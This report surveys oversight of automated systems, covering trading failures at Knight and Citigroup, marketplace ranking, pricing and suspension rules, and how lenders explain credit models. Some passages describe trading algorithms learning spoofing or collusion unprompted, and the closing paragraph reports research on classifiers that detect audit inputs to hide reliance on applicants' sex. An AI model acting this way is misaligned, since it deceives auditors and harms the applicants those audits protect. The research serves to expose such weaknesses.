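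Knight had no control that automatically blocked orders when the firm's exposure grew too large. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have blocked further orders after about a second. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on people watching it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

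It also matters what a limit measures. Knight's purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out across the whole firm, leaving a net position of only about $350 million. A limit on the sum of purchases and short sales would have reflected the danger much better.

SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, in its first case under the market access rule. That was less than 3% of what the error cost Knight, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other firms. Other investors could not control their exposure to the error. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, and some investors got worse prices as a result.

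The case also shows how self-assessment can fail. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, which the chief executive had not noticed. Requiring a named person to sign makes it easier to hold someone to account afterwards, but it prevents little if the reviewers ask the wrong questions.

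### Citigroup's London basket trade, 2022

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader mistakenly entered that value in the field for the number of units, according to The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. The system created a basket of 349 stocks more than 7,600 times as large as intended.

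A pop-up then displayed 711 warning messages, of which only the first 18 lines were immediately visible. The trader could override it without scrolling down. The FCA, in a statement that TipRanks reproduced, gives the amounts at each stage:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the system created | $444 billion |
| Part that Citigroup's controls blocked | $255 billion |
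| Part that reached a trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Shares sold on European exchanges | $1.4 billion |

The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was less than 1% of the mistaken basket but about 24 times what the trader intended to sell. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which probably limited the damage. According to Markets Media, the sales coincided with a sharp fall in some European share indices that lasted a few minutes. The bank's own loss was smaller than the value of the shares sold.

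Unlike Knight's router, Citigroup's systems had limits, but these applied to parts of the basket separately, and there was no hard block to reject it as a whole. Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch* adds that one price control might have suspended some of the orders, but Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% when markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic and never revisited it. Staff who monitored trading in real time were also too slow to escalate the alerts.

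The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, after a 30% discount for settling (FCA, 2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). Tom Ogg, a barrister at 11KBW who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules (11KBW, 2024).

In other markets too, a warning that someone can dismiss unread gives little protection. A loan officer who sees hundreds of alerts about an AI-drafted decision may dismiss them without reading them, as this trader did. Citigroup's experience also shows that a limit can become outdated even when the algorithm stays the same.

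### What changes when the algorithm learns

Knight's fault was hard to find, but sending the same order to the same server would have reproduced it. A fault in a learning system is harder to reproduce because the system changes. Its developers may refit it to new data every week, and some systems adjust while they trade, so the version in the market may no longer be the one that passed the test.

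Frequent small updates can add up to a large change, even though each may be too minor to require a new test. Suppose a model's typical position grows by 2% with each weekly refit. After a year it is 2.8 times as large, though no single weekly change looked unusual. The firm can catch this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully tested, as well as with the previous one.

ESMA warns firms about this build-up of small changes and says they should consider retesting after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also asks them to set pre-trade limits that account for the full range of possible trading signals, including those from systems that may respond differently to the same input.

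*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, by Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), argues that a limit restricts what a system may do but does not reveal whether its way of deciding has drifted from the one the firm approved. Their example is a hedge fund whose trading signal depends on a language model from an outside supplier. If the supplier upgrades the model, the fund's returns could change without any component failing or alert going off.

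One proposed monitor is based on *regret*, the extra cost of deciding without knowing how things will turn out. A firm can calculate an upper bound on regret from its records of costs and decisions, without seeing inside the model, and investigate when that bound moves away from its level at approval. The evidence for the monitor so far comes from synthetic data. It has not yet been shown to be useful in a real market, where costs also change for reasons unrelated to the model.

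The number of trading systems that learn in this way is uncertain. In a 2024 survey of 150 asset managers that Lim and colleagues cite, 40% used AI to analyse large data sets and 25% used it in investment decisions. Using AI in a decision gives it much less control than letting it trade alone. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use in regulatory filings reported a formal governance policy. Some of the others may have policies they did not mention.

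### When nobody intended the manipulation

Learning systems pose a different difficulty for market-abuse law. Spoofing is a familiar form of manipulation in which a trader places large buy orders without meaning to complete them. Other traders see the apparent demand, and the price rises. The spoofer then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

Investigators usually look for signs that the trader planned to place large orders and then cancel them, such as messages or instructions in the code. But an algorithm trained by trial and error and rewarded only for profit may learn that this strategy is profitable. Nobody wrote the strategy, and the developers may not know that the algorithm uses it.

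Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, distinguishes four situations: an AI system may be tricked by someone else's manipulation, disrupt the market by accident, be deliberately used by a person to manipulate the market, or learn to manipulate it by itself. The last is the hardest to deal with legally, because intention, foreseeability and causation are all hard to establish. Two algorithms might even learn to keep prices favourable to themselves without any agreement between their owners.

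Existing EU rules narrow this gap. Supervisors can penalise orders that send misleading signals without proving that anyone meant to mislead, whereas the EU's criminal rules target intentional manipulation. RTS 6 also requires firms to run automated surveillance of their own trading for signs of manipulation, with alerts ready by the next trading day. This surveillance checks order patterns, so it can flag spoofing whether a person or a model devised it. A firm that ignores the alerts will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

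Azzutti would go further and define manipulation more by the harm it does. This would make it easier to deal with an algorithm that has no intentions, but harm alone can't separate manipulation from other trading. Knight moved dozens of share prices sharply and hurt other investors, but its fault was carelessness. A pension fund that sells a large holding also pushes the price down. A harm-based definition would still need a test of whether the orders gave a false picture of supply or demand.

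### Does AI trading need its own rules?

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl make the broader case for special rules in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*. They consider the existing safeguards obsolete for AI and reject a single solution for all of it. They propose that regulators first identify the extra risks of each use, then find the technical features that cause them, and finally decide which features need special treatment. Duties would be proportionate to the method, what it can do, how valid its results are and how critical the application is. These duties would apply from design to retirement, before and after any harm.

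A firm might run two algorithms. One uses a fixed model to predict trading volume so it can spread a client's order over the day. The other learns its own strategy by trial and error and trades a large share of a thinly traded stock. Both need limits and a kill function. Under the approach Azzutti and colleagues favour, the second might also need tests for learned manipulation, approval of the goal its developers reward it for pursuing, and a new review whenever its behaviour shifts.

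The opposing view is that rules should be technology-neutral, applying to all trading algorithms alike. ESMA's guidance largely works this way, though ESMA does not defend this as a principle. It acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but applies both to it. Supervisors are to check how firms take AI into account in their annual self-assessments, and firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

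There are good reasons for neutrality. A price limit blocks a bad order whatever produced it. Knight's software was too simple to count as AI under most definitions, so a regime that reserved strict controls for AI might have applied lighter ones to it. Special rules for AI would also give firms a reason to argue about whether their systems count as AI. RTS 6 is already proportionate in some respects, since it adjusts many duties to the nature, scale and complexity of the firm's business and bases testing on an algorithm's potential effect on the market.

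The claim that existing safeguards are obsolete is therefore too strong for limits, kill functions and named responsibility. If properly connected and maintained, these controls would have stopped or greatly reduced both failures described above. The claim is much more convincing for testing and market abuse, where a system that keeps changing or finds its own strategy creates problems that fixed software does not. ESMA already concedes part of this in its non-binding advice on retraining.

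Regulators could settle much of the disagreement by basing extra duties on what a system does instead of on the term "AI". A duty to retest any algorithm that changes after approval would cover a simple regression that a firm refits every night, but not a neural network that stays fixed. Regulators could set the depth of the test by the algorithm's share of trading in the securities concerned, so that a small experiment would face lighter demands than a system that can move the market.

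## What oversight applies to rankings, prices and suspensions on online marketplaces?

Duties that depend on what a system does are even more useful on online marketplaces than in trading, because one marketplace may use the same data to rank goods, set prices and suspend accounts. A shopper who is shown a slightly worse kettle at the top of the results loses a few pounds at most, but a seller whose account closes in November may lose the sales that keep the business running for the rest of the year. A driver who can't log in earns nothing that day.

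Most of these uses fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list, with worker management as the main exception. The rules come instead from platform and consumer law, and many depend on the platform's size.

### How a marketplace learns what to show first

When a shopper searches for a desk lamp, the marketplace gathers the matching listings, perhaps several thousand. A model scores each one using features such as price, ratings, delivery time and the shopper's past purchases, and the software sorts the listings by score.

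Developers train the model on records of what shoppers clicked and bought, which are biased because people mostly click what they see first. Suppose 80% of shoppers look at the first result and only 10% at the twentieth. A click on the twentieth result is then better evidence that people want the product, and developers can correct for this by giving it eight times the weight of a click on the first. Without a correction, the model tends to keep the same products on top, and a new seller has little chance to rise.

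Someone also has to choose the model's goal. Suppose 4% of the people who see lamp A buy it, and the marketplace earns £2 per sale. For lamp B, 3% buy it and the marketplace earns £4 per sale. Ranking by likely purchases puts A first, but ranking by expected commission puts B first, because B brings in 12p per viewer and A brings in 8p. Both rankings could use the same features, so a seller could not work out the marketplace's goal from a list of features.

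Moving a few places in a ranking can matter a great deal to a seller. In its 2017 decision against Google, the European Commission cited evidence that moving the first search result to third place cuts its clicks by about half. That evidence concerned a general search engine, but a similar loss of clicks on a marketplace could wipe out the profit of a seller with thin margins.

### What platforms must disclose about ranking

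The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, or P2B, protects businesses that sell through online platforms. Under Article 5, a marketplace must set out in its terms the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance, but it does not have to publish its algorithm. If sellers can pay for a better position, the marketplace must also explain how.

Hacker, Cordes and Rochon (2023), in *Regulating Gatekeeper Artificial Intelligence and Data*, read Article 5 as requiring a global explanation of the ranking. Such an explanation is harder to produce for a neural network than an explanation of one result, and it may be of limited use to a seller who wants to know why a particular listing fell.

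The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online platforms, requires platforms to give everyone who uses the service a similar description of the ranking, including any options for changing it. EU consumer law also requires marketplaces to tell shoppers the main parameters. Omitting them counts as an unfair commercial practice, so competitors can take legal action. Hacker and colleagues consider such actions among the most effective incentives to comply.

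A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can become a "very large online platform" under the DSA. It must then assess the systemic risks of its service every year, including those from its ranking systems, and take steps to reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit, give approved researchers access to data, and offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. In June 2025 the Commission made commitments by the marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommendations and its handling of complaints.

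The P2B rules have been enforced less. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes the regulation as dormant for most of its first six years. In November 2025 the Italian regulator ordered Refurbed, an Austrian marketplace, to change its terms, and in January 2026 Booking amended its terms at the end of a deadline set by the French regulator. These cases show that authorities can get platforms to rewrite their terms, but not whether sellers then understand their rankings any better.

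### Which ranking rules still stand?

All of them, as of December 2026, though several could change:

| Rule | What it requires | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| P2B, Article 5 | Main ranking parameters, for sellers | The Commission would repeal it, but the Council's drafts in 2026 kept it |
| DSA, Article 27 | Main parameters of recommendation systems, for all users | The Commission relies on the DSA to replace much of P2B |
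| Consumer Rights Directive | Main ranking parameters, for shoppers | A proposal of November 2026 would amend the directive |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Makes it unfair to omit those parameters | The proposed Digital Fairness Act would turn the directive into a regulation |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | No favouring of a gatekeeper's own products | It uses definitions from P2B |

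The Commission proposed repealing P2B in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus on data, privacy and cybersecurity, arguing that the DSA had made much of P2B redundant. This omnibus is separate from the AI omnibus that delayed the high-risk duties, and it has not become law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands objected to the repeal in an informal negotiating document, *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*. They accepted that some provisions overlap but argued that the two newer laws protect sellers less well. P2B lets each country enforce the rules for businesses established there, whereas the DSA gives oversight mainly to the country where the platform is based, so an Italian seller may depend on a regulator in Ireland. Some of the four had received a "notable number" of complaints about ranking,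 though they gave no count.

The Council's Presidency, which leads negotiations among the member states, took up much of this. Its April note, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposed keeping the rules on terms, ranking and platforms' treatment of their own products indefinitely, and those on suspensions and internal complaints until the end of 2032. A June note, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), kept that compromise and added a review every three years.

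Member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October. But Parliament had not adopted its own, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), and talks on a final text can't start until it does.

If Parliament and the Council repealed Article 5, sellers on most sizeable marketplaces would still get a similar description under the DSA. The bigger losses would be national enforcement and the separate duty to disclose when a platform treats its own products differently. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, notes that the Digital Markets Act relies on P2B to define services such as search engines, so legislators would have to amend the Digital Markets Act first. The Commission's proposal postpones that need by keeping three P2B definitions until 2032.

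### When the marketplace ranks its own products

A marketplace that also sells its own lamps has a reason to rank them first. P2B requires it to disclose this preferential treatment but does not forbid it. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bans it in rankings, but only for "gatekeepers", very large firms that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. Gatekeepers must rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence.

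The ban is meant to work faster than ordinary competition law. In 2010 the Commission opened its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service. It fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the last appeal only in 2024. Under the DMA, the Commission does not have to prove the effect on competition in each case. In March 2025 it told Google of its preliminary view that Google Search still favoured the company's own services.

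Proving favouritism in a learned ranking can be difficult. An investigator could compare the marketplace's own lamp with another seller's lamp that has the same price, rating and delivery time, and see whether the marketplace's lamp ranks higher. But a model that never sees the seller's name could give great weight to fast delivery, which is easiest for products stored in the marketplace's own warehouses. The house brand would then rank well without any instruction to favour it. Using past sales in the ranking raises the same difficulty, because those sales may reflect earlier favouritism.

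Hacker and colleagues argue that the DMA will constrain AI in the digital economy more than the AI Act does, because rankings are central to large platforms but rarely count as high-risk under the AI Act. This is plausible for the few firms the DMA covers. Most platforms are not gatekeepers, however, and their sellers can rely only on the disclosure rules.

### Personalised prices

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online traders to tell consumers, before they buy, when automated decision-making has personalised the price. Traders do not have to disclose what data they used or what others pay. A shopper offered a pair of shoes at £80 may therefore learn that the price is personalised, but not that another shopper was offered the same pair at £72.

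The duty does not cover prices that rise and fall with demand for everyone. It also excludes passenger transport, so airlines and ride-hailing apps need not give this notice with their fares.

Personalised ranking used to be much more common than personalised pricing. A 2018 study for the European Commission tested 160 shopping sites and found that about three in five personalised the order of offers. Price differences were rare and typically below 2%. The study is now eight years old, and outside researchers can easily miss discounts offered only to certain customers.

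Authorities have had some success with individual firms. After consumer groups found that the dating app Tinder charged older users more, the company dropped pricing by age. In 2024 it also promised the Commission it would tell users when it personalised discounts automatically.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires this notice beside the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Penalties can reach $1,000 per violation. The law exempts some financial firms and insurers, and ride-hailing fares that use location only to calculate the distance and duration of a trip. The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the required wording was misleading and violated free speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025 because the notice was factual, and the law took effect the next month.

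A late-2025 study of the grocery app Instacart showed that such a notice can fail to cover large price differences between shoppers. Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, had 437 volunteers check prices for the same goods in the same shops at the same time. Some prices were up to 23% higher for one volunteer than for another. Instacart replied that it assigned the prices at random, without using personal data, and soon ended its price tests. If the prices were random, New York's notice would not have applied, although shoppers who paid more lost as much as they would have if the prices had been based on their data.

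The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would go beyond disclosure by banning traders from using profiling to personalise prices in a way reasonably likely to harm someone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor or vulnerable. As EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, traders would not have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable, which narrows the ban. If a model picked out people in financial trouble from their browsing, and nobody at the firm had labelled them vulnerable, regulators would have to argue about what the firm knew.

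Notices about personal data also do not address pricing algorithms that learn to jointly keep prices high, since every shopper may then see the same inflated price.

### When a platform suspends a seller

Before these laws, a seller could lose an account without learning why. In 2019 Germany's competition authority got Amazon to give up its right to close sellers' accounts immediately without giving reasons. Amazon agreed to give 30 days' notice of ordinary terminations, and to give reasons when it alleged that a seller had broken its rules.

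P2B now gives similar protection across the EU. A platform must send the seller its reasons by the time a suspension takes effect, and must give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether. It can skip the notice in some cases, including repeated breaches of its terms. These exceptions matter because a platform that suspects counterfeiting has good reason to act at once, but at that point an honest seller whom a model has wrongly flagged looks the same as a counterfeiter.

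The DSA sets out what happens when a platform restricts content or accounts because of illegal content or a breach of its terms:

1. The platform sends a *statement of reasons*. It gives the facts, the legal or contractual ground, and whether software detected the problem or made the decision.
2. The seller has at least six months to make a free *internal complaint*. The platform may automate the original suspension, but it cannot decide the complaint by automation alone. Qualified staff must supervise the decision.
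3. The seller can take the dispute to a certified *outside body*, usually for little or no fee. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decision does not bind the platform.
4. The seller can go to court at any stage.

A small seller may still run out of cash before getting a decision. A platform could reduce this harm by letting a suspended seller fulfil existing orders, or by withholding payment only for disputed goods.

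Ordinary ranking changes also fall outside the process. A seller should get a statement of reasons when a marketplace demotes a listing for breaking the rules, but gets nothing when the listing drops just as far because engineers retrained the model. The seller may not be able to tell the difference. The four governments point out that the P2B complaint system also covers technical faults and other measures that affect a seller, while the DSA system covers only illegal content and breaches of terms.

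### When the account is a job

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger protection to people who work through apps, whether they are employees or self-employed. It is meant to protect more than 28 million people, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*.

The main difference from the rules for sellers is that a person must make the original decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a courier's account, although software may flag the courier for suspected fraud. The courier must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and can request a review, to which the platform must respond within two weeks. If the decision violated the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

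At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers, with workers' representatives involved. The staff who oversee these systems need the competence and authority to override them, and protection from dismissal or other punishment for doing so.

A Dutch case shows why having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. Several drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court treated the deactivations as automated decisions under data protection law, because the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

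EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law, and several were far behind as the deadline neared. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, called progress across the EU slow and expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported that Germany had not published a draft by late September and that its upper house had just asked the government for a bill. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps.

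The delay matters because a directive does not normally create duties for private companies until a country adopts it. A courier in a country that is late to adopt it can't simply cite the directive against the app. The courier can still use EU data protection law, as the Uber drivers did, but the data omnibus may weaken that option by letting firms refuse or charge for personal data requests they judge abusive. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study found the proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

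### How often do appeals succeed?

Large platforms send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to the Commission's public DSA Transparency Database. Each entry records whether software found the problem and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Because a deleted listing and a closed business account each count as one entry, a high share of automated decisions may mean only that software removes many listings.

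The database does not record appeals, so figures on reversals come from the platforms' own reports. According to European Commission figures published in 2026, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions since 2024, and platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%.

The share of appeals that sellers win can differ widely from the share of suspensions that were wrong. Suppose a marketplace suspends 1,000 sellers, 100 appeal and 30 win. If the reviewers are right every time, at least 3% of the suspensions were wrong. The other 900 sellers never appealed, so in principle the figure could be as high as 93%. The marketplace could narrow that range by having staff review a random sample of unchallenged suspensions.

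Outside bodies overturned decisions more often. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and sided with the user in 52% of those they closed. People who persist that far probably have stronger cases than most. These disputes also concern social media, where a wrong decision may take away someone's post rather than their income.

Evidence on sellers and workers is thinner. Amazon reported that it stopped more than 700,000 attempts by "bad actors" to open selling accounts in 2023, but this count relies on Amazon's own judgment and doesn't measure how many of those applicants were honest. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas for a 2025 report. Of the 40 who had lost access to an account, nearly half were later cleared of wrongdoing. The sample is small and not representative, but it suggests that mistaken deactivations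 are more than occasional.

### Is size a good stand-in for criticality?

EU law gives most platforms more duties as they grow:

| Type of platform | Usual threshold | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets | Must give reasons for suspensions, but is exempt from the DSA rules on complaints and outside dispute bodies |
| Ordinary | Above those limits | Must handle complaints and take part in outside dispute settlement |
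| Very large | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Must also assess systemic risks and undergo audits |
| Gatekeeper | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users, plus high turnover or market value | May not favour its own products in rankings |

Size is easier to measure than harm, though firms still dispute it. Zalando, a fashion retailer that sells its own stock alongside that of other sellers, argued that only about 30 million of its users counted. In 2025 the EU's General Court accepted the Commission's figure of more than 83 million, because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own goods.

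A marketplace's size is a reasonable proxy for the harm a biased ranking can do, because a site with 100 million shoppers affects more trade than a small one and leaves sellers with fewer alternatives. Size is a much worse proxy for the harm done by a suspension. Suppose a potter earns £3,000 a month, 90% of it through a craft site with 40 staff. A one-month suspension would cost the potter £2,700, and the potter would have no right to an internal complaint under the DSA. A retailer with £50,000 in monthly sales, 2% of them on a very large marketplace, would lose £1,000 in sales from a one-month suspension there and would have access to the full complaints process.

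Small platforms need some relief, because a risk audit has large fixed costs that a site with 40 staff may be unable to pay. The work of handling complaints, by contrast, grows with the number of accounts the site suspends. Legislators could keep the size thresholds for audits but require every platform to have a person review any suspension that cuts off a seller's main income. The Platform Work Directive already comes close to this for workers, because it requires a person to decide on deactivations regardless of the platform's size.

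## What explanation is owed, and can a complex model give it?

A platform that suspends a seller can usually name the rule it thinks the seller broke. A refused loan is harder to explain, because the borrower broke no rule and the credit model may have combined hundreds of variables. The lender also has to explain the model to several people who want different things.

A refused borrower who wants to contest the decision needs to know what data the lender used, perhaps to spot a debt they repaid years ago. If the data are right, the borrower will probably want to know what would get them approved next time. Both questions call for a local explanation, which covers one score. A risk manager needs a global explanation, which covers how the model behaves overall, to judge whether the model makes sense. If scores rise when people miss more payments, something is probably wrong even if no applicant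 complains. A supervisor investigating discrimination has reason to be wary of explanations that the lender prepared.

### What the law requires

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, had assessed her creditworthiness automatically. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" or to justify withholding it. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the Court of Justice what the agency must do in practice.

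The agency owed an explanation even though the operator had refused the contract, because the Court of Justice of the European Union's SCHUFA judgment of 2023 treats a credit score as an automated decision when another firm relies heavily on it. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the new judgment, a firm that owes an explanation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and neither is a full description of every step, according to Helbing in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court suggested that a firm could explain how much different data would have changed the result.

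A firm that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The Court did not prescribe a technique, but a general account of how credit models work would not meet its "actually applied" standard. An approximation that misdescribes this particular model arguably would not either.

The GDPR right covers decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A borrower could use Article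 86 against a lender whose loan officer relied on a score. However, the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the high-risk rules for credit start only in December 2027. It does not cover a shopper whose payment a bank blocks, because fraud detection is not on the list of high-risk uses.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, separately entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment.

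US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days, that gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the standard, which requires the reasons to be specific, include the principal ones, and "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender therefore cannot choose the closest reason on a sample form if it does not describe what the lender's model used.

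The CFPB has since withdrawn some of its guidance. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) announced the withdrawal of 67 documents, by the count in SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). One was CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which told lenders not to use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The online library of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, marks that circular as withdrawn but has no such note on the CFPB's 2023 circular.

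The duty survives because it comes from the statute and its regulation. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025) stresses that the withdrawn documents never had the force of law. NCLC (2025) explains how lawyers can still use them in consumer cases. A lender with a complex model must still give accurate reasons, but it has less official guidance on how to produce them and probably less to fear from the regulator if it gets them wrong.

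### One refusal, several reasons

Suppose an applicant owes £9,000, has been in their job for eight months and has missed no payments. The lender uses a traditional scorecard, which adds up points, and approves anyone with at least 90:

| Feature | Points available | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 40 up to £2,500, 30 up to £7,500, 15 above that | 15 |
| Time in job | 10 under one year, 30 from one to five years, 40 above that | 10 |
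| Missed payments in two years | 50 for none, 25 for one, 0 for more | 50 |
| Total | | 75 |

The applicant can check this by hand. They would pass if they owed £1,500 less, which would add 15 points, or if they stayed in the job for four more months, which would add 20.

Even here, the main reason for the refusal depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The official US commentary on adverse-action notices lets the lender compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Suppose all applicants average 28 points for debt and 31 for time in the job, while those who only just passed average 30 and 20. This applicant is 13 points below the average for all applicants on debt and 21 below on time in the job, so time in the job is the main reason. Compared with those who only just passed, the applicant is 15 points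 below average on debt and 10 below on time in the job, so debt is the main reason.

#### A Shapley attribution

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a model built from hundreds of decision trees, which also gives this applicant 75. The new model has no separate points for each feature, because the effect of debt can depend on how long someone has had their job. An attribution method divides the score among the features after the model has calculated it. One of the most common methods uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP.

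The lender first picks a reference applicant, say someone with £4,000 of debt, five years in the job and no missed payments. It then runs the model on each combination of the two applicants' debt and time in the job:

| | Five years in job | Eight months in job |
|---|---|---|
| £4,000 of debt | 120 | 95 |
| £9,000 of debt | 110 | 75 |

The refused applicant scores 45 points less than the reference. Raising the debt first costs 10 points, but raising it after shortening the time in the job costs 20. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

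- Debt: ½ × [(110 − 120) + (75 − 95)] = −15
- Time in job: ½ × [(95 − 120) + (75 − 110)] = −30

Missed payments get zero because neither applicant has any. The values add up to −45, and the short time in the job counts for twice as much as the debt. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 features, so the software usually samples the combinations or uses shortcuts based on the model's structure.

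The choice of reference again matters. Suppose the lender chooses someone who owes £2,000, has 18 months in the job and scores 107. If the model gives 82 when only that person's debt is changed to match the refused applicant's, and 103 when only the time in the job is changed, debt accounts for 26.5 of the 32 points between the two applicants. Debt is now the main reason for the refusal, although the model and the decision are the same.

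#### A counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding the smallest such change. Suppose that, for someone eight months into a job, each extra £1,000 of debt lowers the score by four points. The applicant needs 15 more points, so the lender could write that it would have approved them if they had owed £3,750 less.

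With the first reference applicant, the attribution therefore identifies the short time in the job as the problem, while the counterfactual identifies debt. Both can be accurate, because the attribution describes how this applicant differs from the reference and the counterfactual describes one way to reach 90. Another way is to stay in the job longer, which would take about 22 more months if the score rises steadily with time in the job. Someone has to decide whether 22 months is a smaller change than £3,750.

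The counterfactual is more useful to an applicant who wants to improve, but it can mislead. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that such advice often assumes a person can change one feature without affecting the others. If the applicant takes a better-paid job to clear the debt, their time in the job resets to zero. The lender may also have refitted its model by the time they reapply. An applicant who wants to contest the decision also needs to see the debt figure the lender used, since both methods take that figure as given.

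### Do the explanations match the model?

These choices matter because many firms rely on such methods. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of firms using AI applied some explainability method, and Shapley values were among the most popular.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including one on German borrowers. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had seen such disagreements in their work, and practitioners often settled them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

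A firm can also build a model to mislead attribution software. The software often tests a model on made-up applicants, many of whom look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that detected the made-up cases and treated them differently. On the German credit data, one classifier decided real cases by the applicant's sex and made-up cases by an innocuous variable. LIME, another popular attribution method, picked out the innocuous variable. SHAP could be fooled too, though less easily. A 2021 paper by some of the same researchers showed that developers could also manipulate counterfactuals to look equally demanding for two groups while hiding an easier route to approval for one.

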